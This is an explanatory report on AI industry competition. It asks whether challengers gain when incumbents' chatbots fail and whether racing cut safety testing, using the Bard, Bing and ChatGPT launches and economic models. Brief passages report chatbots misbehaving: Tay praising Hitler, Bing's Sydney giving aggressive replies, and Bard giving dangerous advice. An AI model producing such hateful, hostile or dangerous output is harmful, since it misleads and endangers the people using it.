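# Do smaller AI companies gain when larger ones fail, and does competition make AI releases less safe?

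## The two claims and the companies they concern

A few companies develop general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write text and software, and carry out longer tasks for users. These companies compete for customers, researchers and investors' money. Their systems sometimes misbehave, occasionally in public. Commentators and researchers have drawn two conclusions about what happens after such incidents.

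The *gain claim* is that a challenger gains lasting customers, revenue or staff because an incumbent's AI system failed. The *racing claim* is that more competition makes developers do less safety work before releasing their systems. An *incumbent* is the company with the larger share of a market at a given time, and a *challenger* is a company with a much smaller share. In web search in 2022, Google was the incumbent and OpenAI a challenger.

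The gain claim covers only lasting gains that a challenger makes because a larger company fails. A jump in downloads that fades within a month does not count, nor does growth that the challenger would have had anyway from a better model or a lower price. The racing claim also depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A developer that tests its system for months still fits the claim if it would have tested for longer with weaker rivals or none.

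Both claims have serious proponents. After a mishap with Google's Gemini in early 2024, a columnist argued in Every's *Can a Startup Kill ChatGPT* that the large chatbot makers were vulnerable to start-ups. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the racing claim, arguing that companies often race to offer the first product rather than the safest. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an international expert review of the science, that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

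### How the claims connect

Both claims concern what a company loses when its product fails. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the ordinary economics of product safety. If buyers can tell how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation will suffer too. A company that expects this will spend on safety out of self-interest. The gain claim describes the same process from the rival's side, since customers can hardly punish a company for a failure if they have no rival to switch to.

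*Safety spending* is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer gives to testing and reducing risk instead of to speed or performance. An example is an extra month in which specialists try to provoke a finished system into misbehaving. Suppose that this month would lower the chance of a public failure from *p* to *q*, that a failure would cost the developer *F* customers, and that waiting would cost it *W* customers, who sign up with a rival in the meantime. On customer numbers alone, the month pays if

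(*p* − *q*) × *F* > *W*.

In an invented example, a month of testing cuts the risk of a failure from 10 to 4 percent, and a failure would drive away 2 million customers. Testing then saves 120,000 customers on average, so it is worth doing if the delay would lose the developer 80,000. If a failure would drive away only 1 million, testing saves 60,000 and the developer does better to release at once.

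The gain claim is about the part of *F* that goes to a challenger, while the racing claim is mostly about *W*. A strong rival can raise both, because it attracts customers who leave after a failure as well as those who tire of waiting. Evidence that failures send customers to rivals therefore would not refute the racing claim, nor would evidence of hurried releases show that companies lose nothing when they fail. Whether competition makes releases less safe depends on which of *F* and *W* grows faster as competition increases, and that may differ between markets.

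*W* depends heavily on *first-mover advantage*, the lasting extra share or profit that comes from releasing before competitors. Releasing a chatbot a year early, for example, gives its maker an extra year of users' questions and corrections to improve it with. But Askell and her two co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, warn that the advantage may not exist in AI. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars argue that in many industries they do better than the first company to release. If so, companies gain less from speed and feel less pressure to skimp on testing. Askell and her co-authors therefore present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first has at least moderate value.

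Where that value is high, the result may be a *race to the bottom*, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might, and all end up less safe than they would jointly choose. For example, two developers might each prefer to test for three months but release after one for fear that the other will. This is a stronger condition than the racing claim, which would also hold if competition only shortened testing that had been needlessly long.

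Some theoretical models include both forces. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci consider two firms that choose when to release. A firm that releases early and proves safe keeps more than half the market after its rival arrives, which gives firms a reason to hurry. But if both release early and only one product is safe, its maker takes the whole market, so firms also have a reason to care about safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), outsiders may discover that a developer skipped its precautions, in which case nobody adopts its product.

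The sum above leaves out an important kind of harm. *F* counts the customers a company loses, but many of the people an AI system harms are not its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver who chose it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of another person without consent. The victim is harmed but has no subscription to cancel. Buyers also find it hard to judge the safety of a complex system before something goes wrong. So even if the gain claim were always true, the loss of customers would be a poor guide to how much society would want companies to spend on safety.

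### Where the customers go

A failure can move customers in several ways, and only some of them help a challenger. In *business stealing*, one company gains customers that another loses, as when a law firm cancels its ChatGPT subscription and buys Claude instead. *Market expansion* is growth in the total number of users, which lets one company gain users without another losing them. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing scholar, described something like it in Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026). During a consumer campaign against OpenAI in early 2026, Anthropic's active users rose steeply while OpenAI's stayed roughly flat. These totals don't show whether users switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, though, because OpenAI's total would also stay flat if many users left and as many new ones arrived.

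*Switching cost* is what a customer loses in time, money or saved context by changing supplier. An assistant that has spent a year learning someone's habits and preferences is hard to leave, because a new one would have to learn them from scratch. High switching costs weaken the gain claim by shrinking *F*, since annoyed customers stay, and strengthen the racing claim by making it more valuable to sign customers up early.

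It is also possible that nobody gains. One company's failure can harm its competitors if customers or investors come to distrust the whole product type, an effect called *contagion*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes the warning Anthropic gave when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The company told investors that a serious safety incident at any leading developer could lead to reputational damage, public backlash and sweeping regulation across the industry, even if its own models were not at fault. Contagion is plausible because developers build their systems in similar ways. In the model of Choi and colleagues, that similarity makes news that a rival's product is unsafe bad news about one's own.

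Contagion gives companies conflicting incentives. A company that fails does not have to compensate its competitors for the damage it causes them, so it has too little reason to be careful. But each company also has a reason to care how the others behave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes comments on both pressures. One predicted that market forces would push firms to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was likely. Another said that developers would want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident. One suggestion is that developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another.

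### Malfunctions, disliked decisions and inferior products

A *deployment failure* is harmful, false or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system, in use or in testing, that is serious enough to become public. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a collection of disputes over AI systems, includes the case of a customer who took Air Canada to court after the airline's chatbot gave them wrong information. This case complicates the claim that smaller AI companies gain when larger ones fail, because an angry customer could change airlines without affecting the AI market.

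Companies also lose customers when they make decisions that people dislike. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for contract terms with the US Defense Department that would keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The talks collapsed, and within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. According to The Indian Express' *For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competition is deeply personal*, Claude rose to first place in Apple's App Store, more than a million people a day downloaded it, and at least one OpenAI employee left for Anthropic. The challenger seemed to take users and staff from the incumbent, but ChatGPT had not malfunctioned, and more testing would not have prevented the episode. The newspaper compares Anthropic to the ride-hailing company Lyft, which presented itself as the kinder alternative in 2017 while its larger rival Uber went through a series of scandals.

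Perhaps customers most often leave because a better product has come along. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed this largely to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. He mentions seasonal effects as another possible cause, but does not attribute the slowdown to any incident.

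The distinction matters because each kind of departure gives companies a different incentive. If customers leave over malfunctions, companies have reason to test their systems. If customers leave over a contract or a political stance, companies have reason to choose their partners and announcements more carefully, which may have nothing to do with how their systems behave. If customers leave mainly for better models, companies have reason to improve performance quickly, which is the pressure that the racing claim describes. A study that combines the three could count cases that reward speed as evidence that "customers punish bad behaviour".

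Some real episodes are hard to classify. The Korean company Scatter Lab faced a backlash in late 2020 and early 2021 over its chatbot Lee Luda, which produced hate speech, a malfunction, and drew on personal data from a dating app without consent, a decision. The *Every* column is also hard to classify, because its case for the start-ups rested partly on the Gemini mishap and partly on an impression that ChatGPT's answers had been getting worse. A workable test is whether more safety spending before release would have prevented what customers objected to.

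### Which company is the smaller one

Which companies count as small or large in the claim that smaller AI companies gain when larger ones fail depends on the market and the year. OpenAI was the challenger when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and caught Google "unawares", as TechTarget put it. The Conversation's *Google's search business doesn't have to be killed by AI chatbots* places Google at the forefront of the research behind such systems and observes that established firms often hold back for fear that a new business will damage the one they have. An incumbent may therefore delay a release as much to protect its revenue as to protect its users, and a rival that ends the delay has not necessarily reduced safety work.

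By 2024 OpenAI was the incumbent in chatbots. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, was a challenger there but still the incumbent in search.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is even harder to classify as a smaller or larger company. It had under 1 percent of the mobile-app market, against roughly 79 percent for ChatGPT, in data reported by the Robert H. Smith School of Business that end in December 2025. But its revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* explains that the two companies count revenue differently: Anthropic includes all sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI subtracts the partners' share. Still, most of Anthropic's business comes from companies, especially from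 software engineers, and a failure of its coding tools would now test the claim that smaller companies gain when larger ones fail, with OpenAI as the company that might gain.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Histories of particular launches give the order of events and often the participants' stated reasons, but they cannot show what a company would have done if its rival had not acted. Economic models answer that kind of question exactly, but only under their assumptions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces models of racing back to studies of patent races around 1980. These models can establish the conditions under which rivalry erodes safety, but not that those conditions hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes this point about both models and experiments, and adds that competition need not always reduce safety.

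Experiments come closest to showing cause and effect, because the researcher controls the rivalry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simplified race leaned more towards the unsafe option. A board of directors with lawyers, regulators and a reputation may not behave like a volunteer in a game.

Usage data show what customers did but not why. Surveys collect customers' stated reasons, which may not match their behavior. Share prices reflect investors' expectations within hours of a failure, but only for listed companies. Anthropic joined the stock market only in November 2026, and OpenAI had still not done so. Older industries have decades of accidents and recalls to study, but customers buy, use and replace their products quite differently from AI.

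Company documents are the evidence closest to the release decision, but companies write them with an audience in mind. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A finance professor consulted by CBS noted that companies going public routinely list a wide range of risks. The admission is therefore much better evidence of what Anthropic considers possible than of how it will act when a rival is a month ahead.

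An ideal test of whether smaller companies gain would take many similar AI markets, make the incumbent's system fail in a randomly chosen half, and follow the challengers for several years. A test of the racing claim would randomly vary the number and closeness of rivals across such markets and measure safety spending before each release. Neither experiment is possible, because there are only a handful of leading developers and they sell into one connected market. Causing failures on purpose would also be indefensible. Real failures happen amid new models, price cuts and political disputes, which makes their effects hard to isolate. Observers also lack the most important data, which are the problems that arose during development and the results of internal tests. Developers have this information, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, much of it never leaves the company.

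## The early chatbot period, 2022 to 2023

Google had a working chatbot more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started it as a side project, and in 2020 the company described it in a research paper under the name Meena. His team wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form. Google's leaders refused, which Gaurav Nemade, then a product manager on the project, said was because Meena fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness. His account appears in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business.

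De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer gave the system more data and computing power, renamed it LaMDA and tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives did not agree to a public demonstration. In late 2021 the two men left and founded Character.AI, which lets people chat with imitations of famous figures or stock characters. Shazeer later said they had expected to have "more luck launching stuff as a startup". Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom the company later fired, said Google dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy. That August Google let the public try LaMDA through an app, but only in structured scenarios, not open conversation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

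Google's staff had a recent example of the risks in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 because users had goaded it into praising Hitler. Google also had an unusually profitable business to protect, since search advertising brought in most of its parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A Google spokesman said the delays were because a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day.

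Meta, the owner of Facebook, did release its chatbots. The first, Blenderbot, came out in August 2022 and changed the subject if a user asked about religion. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said it was boring "because it was made safe", according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a January 2023 Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Blenderbot made racist comments anyway, but Meta defended it and left it online.

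Meta's next system, Galactica, did worse. It was a language model for scientists, trained on material including 48 million papers, and Meta advertised it as able to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. It also produced convincing falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Meta took down the public demonstration on 17 November 2022 after three days of criticism, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. Meta left the code available, and LeCun complained about the public's reaction, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

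OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. It made things up too, but more than a million people used it within five days.

### The argument that a start-up had less to lose

At a Google staff meeting in early December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, according to a CNBC report copied by Newsio (2022). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of the AI division, said that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would harm the company more, because people have to trust the answers they get from it. Dean said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Billions of people used Google's search engine at the time, while about a million used ChatGPT. That same week, James Manyika, another senior Google executive, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison,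 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

A Google employee told the Washington Post that people felt OpenAI had "fewer sins to pay for than these incumbent companies" and that it could therefore "get away with this for now".

Dean and the employee were describing different advantages. Dean was talking about what a large company puts at risk. If LaMDA had started spreading hateful misinformation, users might have begun to doubt Google's search results as well. The employee thought the public might forgive a newcomer for an error that it would hold against Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged low expectations, telling users in December that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

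The different receptions of Galactica and ChatGPT seem to support the employee's view, but they may have had as much to do with what each company had promised as with its size. The two systems came out within weeks of each other, and both invented facts. Meta took Galactica offline after criticism, while ChatGPT, from the start-up OpenAI, became a sensation. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for science, where invented facts do particular damage, while OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for general conversation. Meta also chose to withdraw Galactica, having kept Blenderbot online through an arguably uglier scandal.

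Google stood to lose money as well as trust. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links does, and it could make Google liable if the answer was harmful or plagiarised. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until she left in a dispute over a critical paper, told the Post that the company had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. She thought it might take the risk once ChatGPT threatened its core business. In the earlier sum, Google had lost little by being cautious while *W*, the number of customers it would lose by waiting, was close to zero.

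Microsoft does not fit the argument neatly. It was one of the largest companies in the world and had already been through the Tay disaster, yet it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, before Google did. Mollman (2023) credited its lead partly to the Tay episode. Microsoft fits better if we consider only the search market, where Bing had under 3 percent of worldwide use, so Microsoft had little search business to lose even though it had a reputation to protect.

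Start-ups could evidently release early because they had little to lose, but not all of them did. Anthropic delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. A 2023 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The study was about *costly signals*, which are actions that others find believable because the sender loses something by taking them. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

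OpenAI was one of the cautious companies in image generation. In spring 2022 it began admitting people from a waiting list to DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Google announced a similar system, Imagen, but did not release it. In August Stability AI, a start-up, released Stable Diffusion as a file that anyone could download and run. The company could not take back downloaded copies or control what people made with them. About a month later OpenAI dropped its waiting list, saying that improvements to its safety systems had made this possible. Gizmodo reported that Google was still showing journalists early examples of its image and video systems in November.

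Stability AI's opportunity came from its rivals' restrictions on access to DALL-E 2 and Imagen, neither of which had failed in public. The start-up also attracted staff, including David Ha, a well-known researcher who left Google and warned on Twitter that it might go down in history as the company that trained a generation of engineers for its competitors. The order of events is also consistent with the racing claim, but OpenAI had been widening access to DALL-E 2 for months before Stable Diffusion appeared and may have been about to open it anyway.

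### From "code red" to Bard

In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal alarm about competition. They also decided that the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if Google called them "experiments", employees said in Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation. Google was in effect seeking the leniency that people were showing OpenAI. It also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing possible harms. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, summoned four employees on a Friday afternoon shortly before Christmas, disrupting their weekend, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). By the end of January, managers had told one AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according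 to an internal memo reported by Fortune (2023).

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, and said it was testing the chatbot before a wider release. The next day Microsoft presented its new Bing, which used OpenAI's technology. Google showed Bard again on 8 February at a Paris event that it said it had originally planned for other search features.

By then people had noticed that one of Bard's answers in Google's promotional material was wrong, a mistake a web search would have caught. Tercek reports in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics* that Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 percent that day and the company lost about $100 billion in market value, while Microsoft's shares rose 3 percent. The loss was large for one wrong answer in an advertisement, and it probably reflected some fear of the rival search product Microsoft had just launched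 as well as disappointment with Bard. An event study, which compares a share's movement with the movement expected from the wider market, could remove the effect of general market swings but could not easily separate two pieces of news a day apart.

Within days, users also reported inaccurate answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known by its internal codename, Sydney. Some published disturbing or aggressive conversations with it. Microsoft called the product a work in progress and limited the length of chats, because the chatbot's worst behaviour seemed to occur in long conversations. Microsoft had withdrawn its earlier chatbot, Tay, but it kept this one available.

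OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March. On 21 March, Google opened Bard to some members of the public, while admitting that the chatbot was imperfect. Less than four months earlier, Google had told its staff why it should not hurry to release one.

### Who gained

Bing offers the most direct test of whether smaller companies gain when larger ones fail, because it competed with Google before and after Bard's error and outsiders measured its share. StatCounter, a web-analytics company, estimates search engines' shares from the visits they send to websites. Search Engine Land's *One year later* compared StatCounter's figures for February 2023 and January 2024.

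| Share of search | February 2023 | January 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, United States | 6.35% | 7.87% | +1.52 |
| Google, United States | 88.96% | 87.46% | −1.50 |
| Bing, worldwide | 2.81% | 3.43% | +0.62 |
| Google, worldwide | 93.37% | 91.47% | −1.90 |

The American figures look like business stealing on a small scale, with Bing gaining almost exactly what Google lost. Even so, they may overstate Bing's gain. The new Bing launched on 7 February, so the starting month already includes three weeks of it. Windows Central's *Despite its big OpenAI push, Microsoft's Bing search market share decreases year-over-year* also used StatCounter's data and found a fall. Because the direction of the change depends on the comparison used, these figures are weak evidence for any claim about lasting gains.

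Other measures show more people using Bing. It passed 100 million daily users for the first time after the chatbot arrived, according to IBTimes UK's *Bing market share stagnant since its debut, new statistics show*. Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft's Bing*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, gives mobile app data from the research company SensorTower. A month before the relaunch, people were spending 33 percent less time on Bing than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2023, its monthly users in the United States more than doubled from the year before, to 3.1 million, and by the end of the year it had 4.4 million. Bing could add users with little change in its share if the new users searched with it only occasionally, or if people were searching more overall.

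Bard's error can explain little of this growth. Bing had a new feature that Google's main search engine lacked, and in October Microsoft added OpenAI's latest image generator to Bing. If users had been punishing chatbots for bad behaviour, they would have had at least as much reason to avoid Bing. Samsung reportedly considered replacing Google with Bing on its phones. That switch might have moved far more users than either company's mistakes did, but the Bloomberg investigation presented Samsung's interest as a sign of the advantage of being first.

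Microsoft didn't need to win the search market for its bet to pay off. It had said that one percentage point of search could bring in another $2 billion of revenue, and it was also putting OpenAI's technology into its office software and selling it to other businesses. In *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, Meyer (2023) judged in October 2023 that the gamble seemed to be working out well for the company. Microsoft did succeed, but its success didn't depend on Google failing.

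OpenAI gained the most. By April 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Microsoft had recently committed billions of dollars more to OpenAI. Very few of ChatGPT's users can have come from Galactica, a specialist demonstration that had been public for three days. Google's caution is a better explanation, because Google was the company best placed to offer the public an open-ended chatbot and had not done so.

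The product also mattered. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the Washington Post that OpenAI's underlying technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. But OpenAI had spent two years using ratings from members of the public to improve its models. Its willingness to release had therefore helped it build a better product. Not every large company had been holding back. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Assistant had been on sale for years, and *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War* attributes their disappointing record to technical limits and business miscalculations.

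Character.AI benefited even more directly from Google's caution. Its founders left Google because the company would not release their work. They also learned quickly from real users. When Shazeer first applied user feedback to the product, engagement rose by more than 30 percent.

The search start-ups did less well, although they had similar technology and no large advertising business to protect. Neeva, run by the former Google executive Sridhar Ramaswamy, added a chat interface to its search engine but closed the engine in May 2023, three months after Bard's error. Its founders said that persuading people to try a new search engine had been harder than persuading them to pay for one. Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had told investors the previous December that changing people's habits was a huge hurdle for any challenger to Google.

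Perplexity and You.com, which also offered search by chat, stayed in business. But Google and Bing together held 95.3 percent of American search in both months in the table, so all other search engines combined gained no share there. Worldwide, the others gained about 1.3 percentage points, but they include long-established engines such as Russia's Yandex. StatCounter's method may also undercount services that answer a question without sending the user to a website, as chat-based search often does. Even so, there was no visible rush to Google's smallest competitors after its mistake in February 2023.

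### How rivalry changed release decisions

The claim that competition makes AI releases less safe has better support from this period, much of it from two investigations in April 2023. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents. The New York Times spoke to 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and Communications Today reprinted the Times article as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

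Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for release. In December 2022, after the code red, Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for upholding the company's AI principles, told her team in a meeting that some compromises might be necessary to speed up releases. Child safety would still require a full score. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99. This is among the evidence from the period that most closely fits the racing claim, because a manager proposed lowering a standard to speed up releases. But her suggestion concerned only one category of harm, and it does not show what score Bard actually got.

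Walker, the lawyer, had meanwhile told executives on Google's technology review council to fast-track AI projects. In a recording the Times reviewed, Gennai described Walker's message as "This is the company priority". Some executives replied that they would maintain safety standards.

Google asked employees to try Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could have killed someone. In February an employee posted a plea not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed the post. In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

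Gennai disputes this. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees also thought the company had sufficiently tested Bard and that it was safer than competing chatbots. Google did restrict the first release, so the objections may have had some effect.

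Nemade, who had watched Google hold Meena back, told Bloomberg that the code red had brought positive effects. Another former employee said that before the code red, engineers could have trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models. Some employees argued that early release would bring feedback that improved the technology faster. Some of the delay that competition removed may have been bureaucracy, and losing that did not necessarily make anyone less safe.

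About ten months before Bard's launch, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking, but the company went ahead. In March 2023 Sam Schillace, a technology executive there, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. He believed that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. Bing's small gain in market share over the following year does little to support this strong version of first-mover advantage.

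Microsoft had also moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups in October 2022, and it laid off the rest in mid-March 2023. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that six years of such work had allowed the company to move "nimbly and thoughtfully". She said that linking the chatbot to Bing's search results had made it more accurate.

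Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. His decision, the warnings and the October reorganisation all came before ChatGPT's release, which complicates the common story that ChatGPT started the race. Microsoft may well have been racing, but in search it was a challenger hoping to take customers from Google, and it would have had that motive even if ChatGPT had failed.

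After ChatGPT's launch, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI. Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's fundamental AI research, answered that the company was always looking for efficient reviews but its priority was to make the right decisions. The memos are evidence that Meta was under pressure to move faster, but not that it hurried any particular release.

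With GPT-4, OpenAI published the *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks that names "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards" as a particular concern. OpenAI said this was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. It also recruited forecasters with strong track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the release more quietly would each slow the race.

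OpenAI did not wait the further six months. It said the launch balanced limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from the public, but did not explain why the forecasters' longer delay would have been a worse balance. It also said it had learned from recent launches that keeping publicity quiet has limited effect when anyone can easily try a new ability.

The six months do seem to have made GPT-4 safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. OpenAI therefore spent more time on safety even though it was worried about racing, but perhaps less than it would have without rivals.

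Other releases in those months weaken the example. Delaying GPT-4 did little to slow the race while OpenAI and its partner Microsoft were speeding it up with ChatGPT and the new Bing. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for release since early August 2022, and it launched ChatGPT on the older GPT-3.5 in the middle of that period. CSET argued that ChatGPT's success overshadowed the system card as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4, so some of the public had been using a version of the model for five weeks before OpenAI released it.

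### One chain of events

These launches influenced one another, so they can't be counted as independent evidence for or against each claim. Tay made Google more cautious, which led Shazeer and De Freitas to found Character.AI. ChatGPT's success led to Google's code red, and Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year later, most of the events that followed would have happened differently or not at all. Google, Microsoft and Meta were responding to the same shock, so they don't provide three separate confirmations of the racing claim.

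It is also unclear how much later Google would have released a chatbot without ChatGPT. According to Lemoine, Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, said the company had been demonstrating AI answers in search internally since early 2022. If those plans were serious, competition may have brought Bard's release forward by only a few months, or only changed the state in which Google was willing to release it.

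The press accounts also overrepresent people who were unhappy, many of whom spoke anonymously, because employees who thought the reviews had gone well had less reason to call a reporter. The companies' replies have the opposite bias. Recordings and documents are more reliable than either. The recording of Gennai is enough to refute the idea that fear for its reputation always makes a large company cautious, but it cannot show how often competition lowers standards, or by how much.

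This period offers little evidence on whether smaller AI companies gain when larger ones fail, because no failure was limited to one company. Google's and Microsoft's first demonstrations in February 2023 both contained factual errors, Bing's chatbot gave hostile replies soon afterwards, and ChatGPT had been producing made-up facts since November 2022. A user who stopped trusting Bard in February had no clearly more reliable chatbot to switch to.

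## Theory of release timing: when one company's failure helps another

Economists can use models to study what happens when one company's product fails and its rival's works, which did not occur in the early chatbot launches. They can also ask whether challengers and incumbents have different reasons for releasing early, as the history of Google and OpenAI suggests.

### Why a challenger may release sooner

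An incumbent's new product often takes sales from its old one. Arrow (1962), in *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what two inventors would gain from a much cheaper production method. An inventor who licenses the method to a competitive industry can earn *P′*, the full monopoly profit from it. A monopolist that already earns *P* from the old method gains only *P′* − *P*. Arrow concluded that existing monopoly power strongly discourages further innovation. Economists later named this the *replacement effect*, according to the Minneapolis Fed.

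Suppose a search company earns $10 billion a year, and a chatbot would earn $12 billion but destroy the search business. The chatbot is worth $2 billion to the search company and $12 billion to a start-up. If launching costs $3 billion, including the average cost of any failures, only the start-up launches. Suppose its launch will cut the search company's profits to $4 billion, and launching a chatbot too would bring them back to $8 billion. The search company now gains $4 billion by launching, which is more than the $3 billion cost, so it launches. Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT fits this pattern.

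Arrow was writing about cheaper production, not release dates, and he assumed that no rival could enter the monopolist's market. If rivals can enter, an incumbent may innovate first. *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* reports that Gilbert and Newbery showed in 1982 that an incumbent has a reason to innovate before a newcomer that would otherwise share its market, and that Reinganum found in 1983 that this motive can outweigh the replacement effect, but only if the innovation is not so large that it makes the old technology irrelevant. New products can also reverse Arrow's ranking. In one model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, a monopolist gains more from adding a new product than a separate company would if the new product is better than the old one. The monopolist can set the two prices together, while separate companies would undercut each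 other.

A challenger also has less reputation to lose, as Google's executives argued in December 2022, and it may have fewer assets. A company is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay in full for the harm it is liable for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person would pay no more than if the accident did $30,000 of harm.

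Let *x* be a company's spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *h* the harm an accident would do, and *y* the company's assets. The best level of spending for society minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

If the law makes the company pay for every accident it causes, and the company cares only about its average profit, it instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*.

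When *y* is smaller than *h*, the company spends too little. If *y* is low enough, it spends nothing.

For example, suppose a safety test costs $1.5 million and lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2 to 1 percent. The test prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is well worth doing. A company with $5 billion would do it, but a company with $100 million would skip it because the test would save it only $1 million in expected payments.

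A negligence rule changes the result because a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. If courts regard the test as proper care, a company that runs it owes nothing after an accident. The smaller company then saves 2 percent of $100 million, or $2 million, and the test is worth its cost. Shavell found that companies with very few assets would still be careless under this rule, but that some companies unable to pay for the whole harm would take full care.

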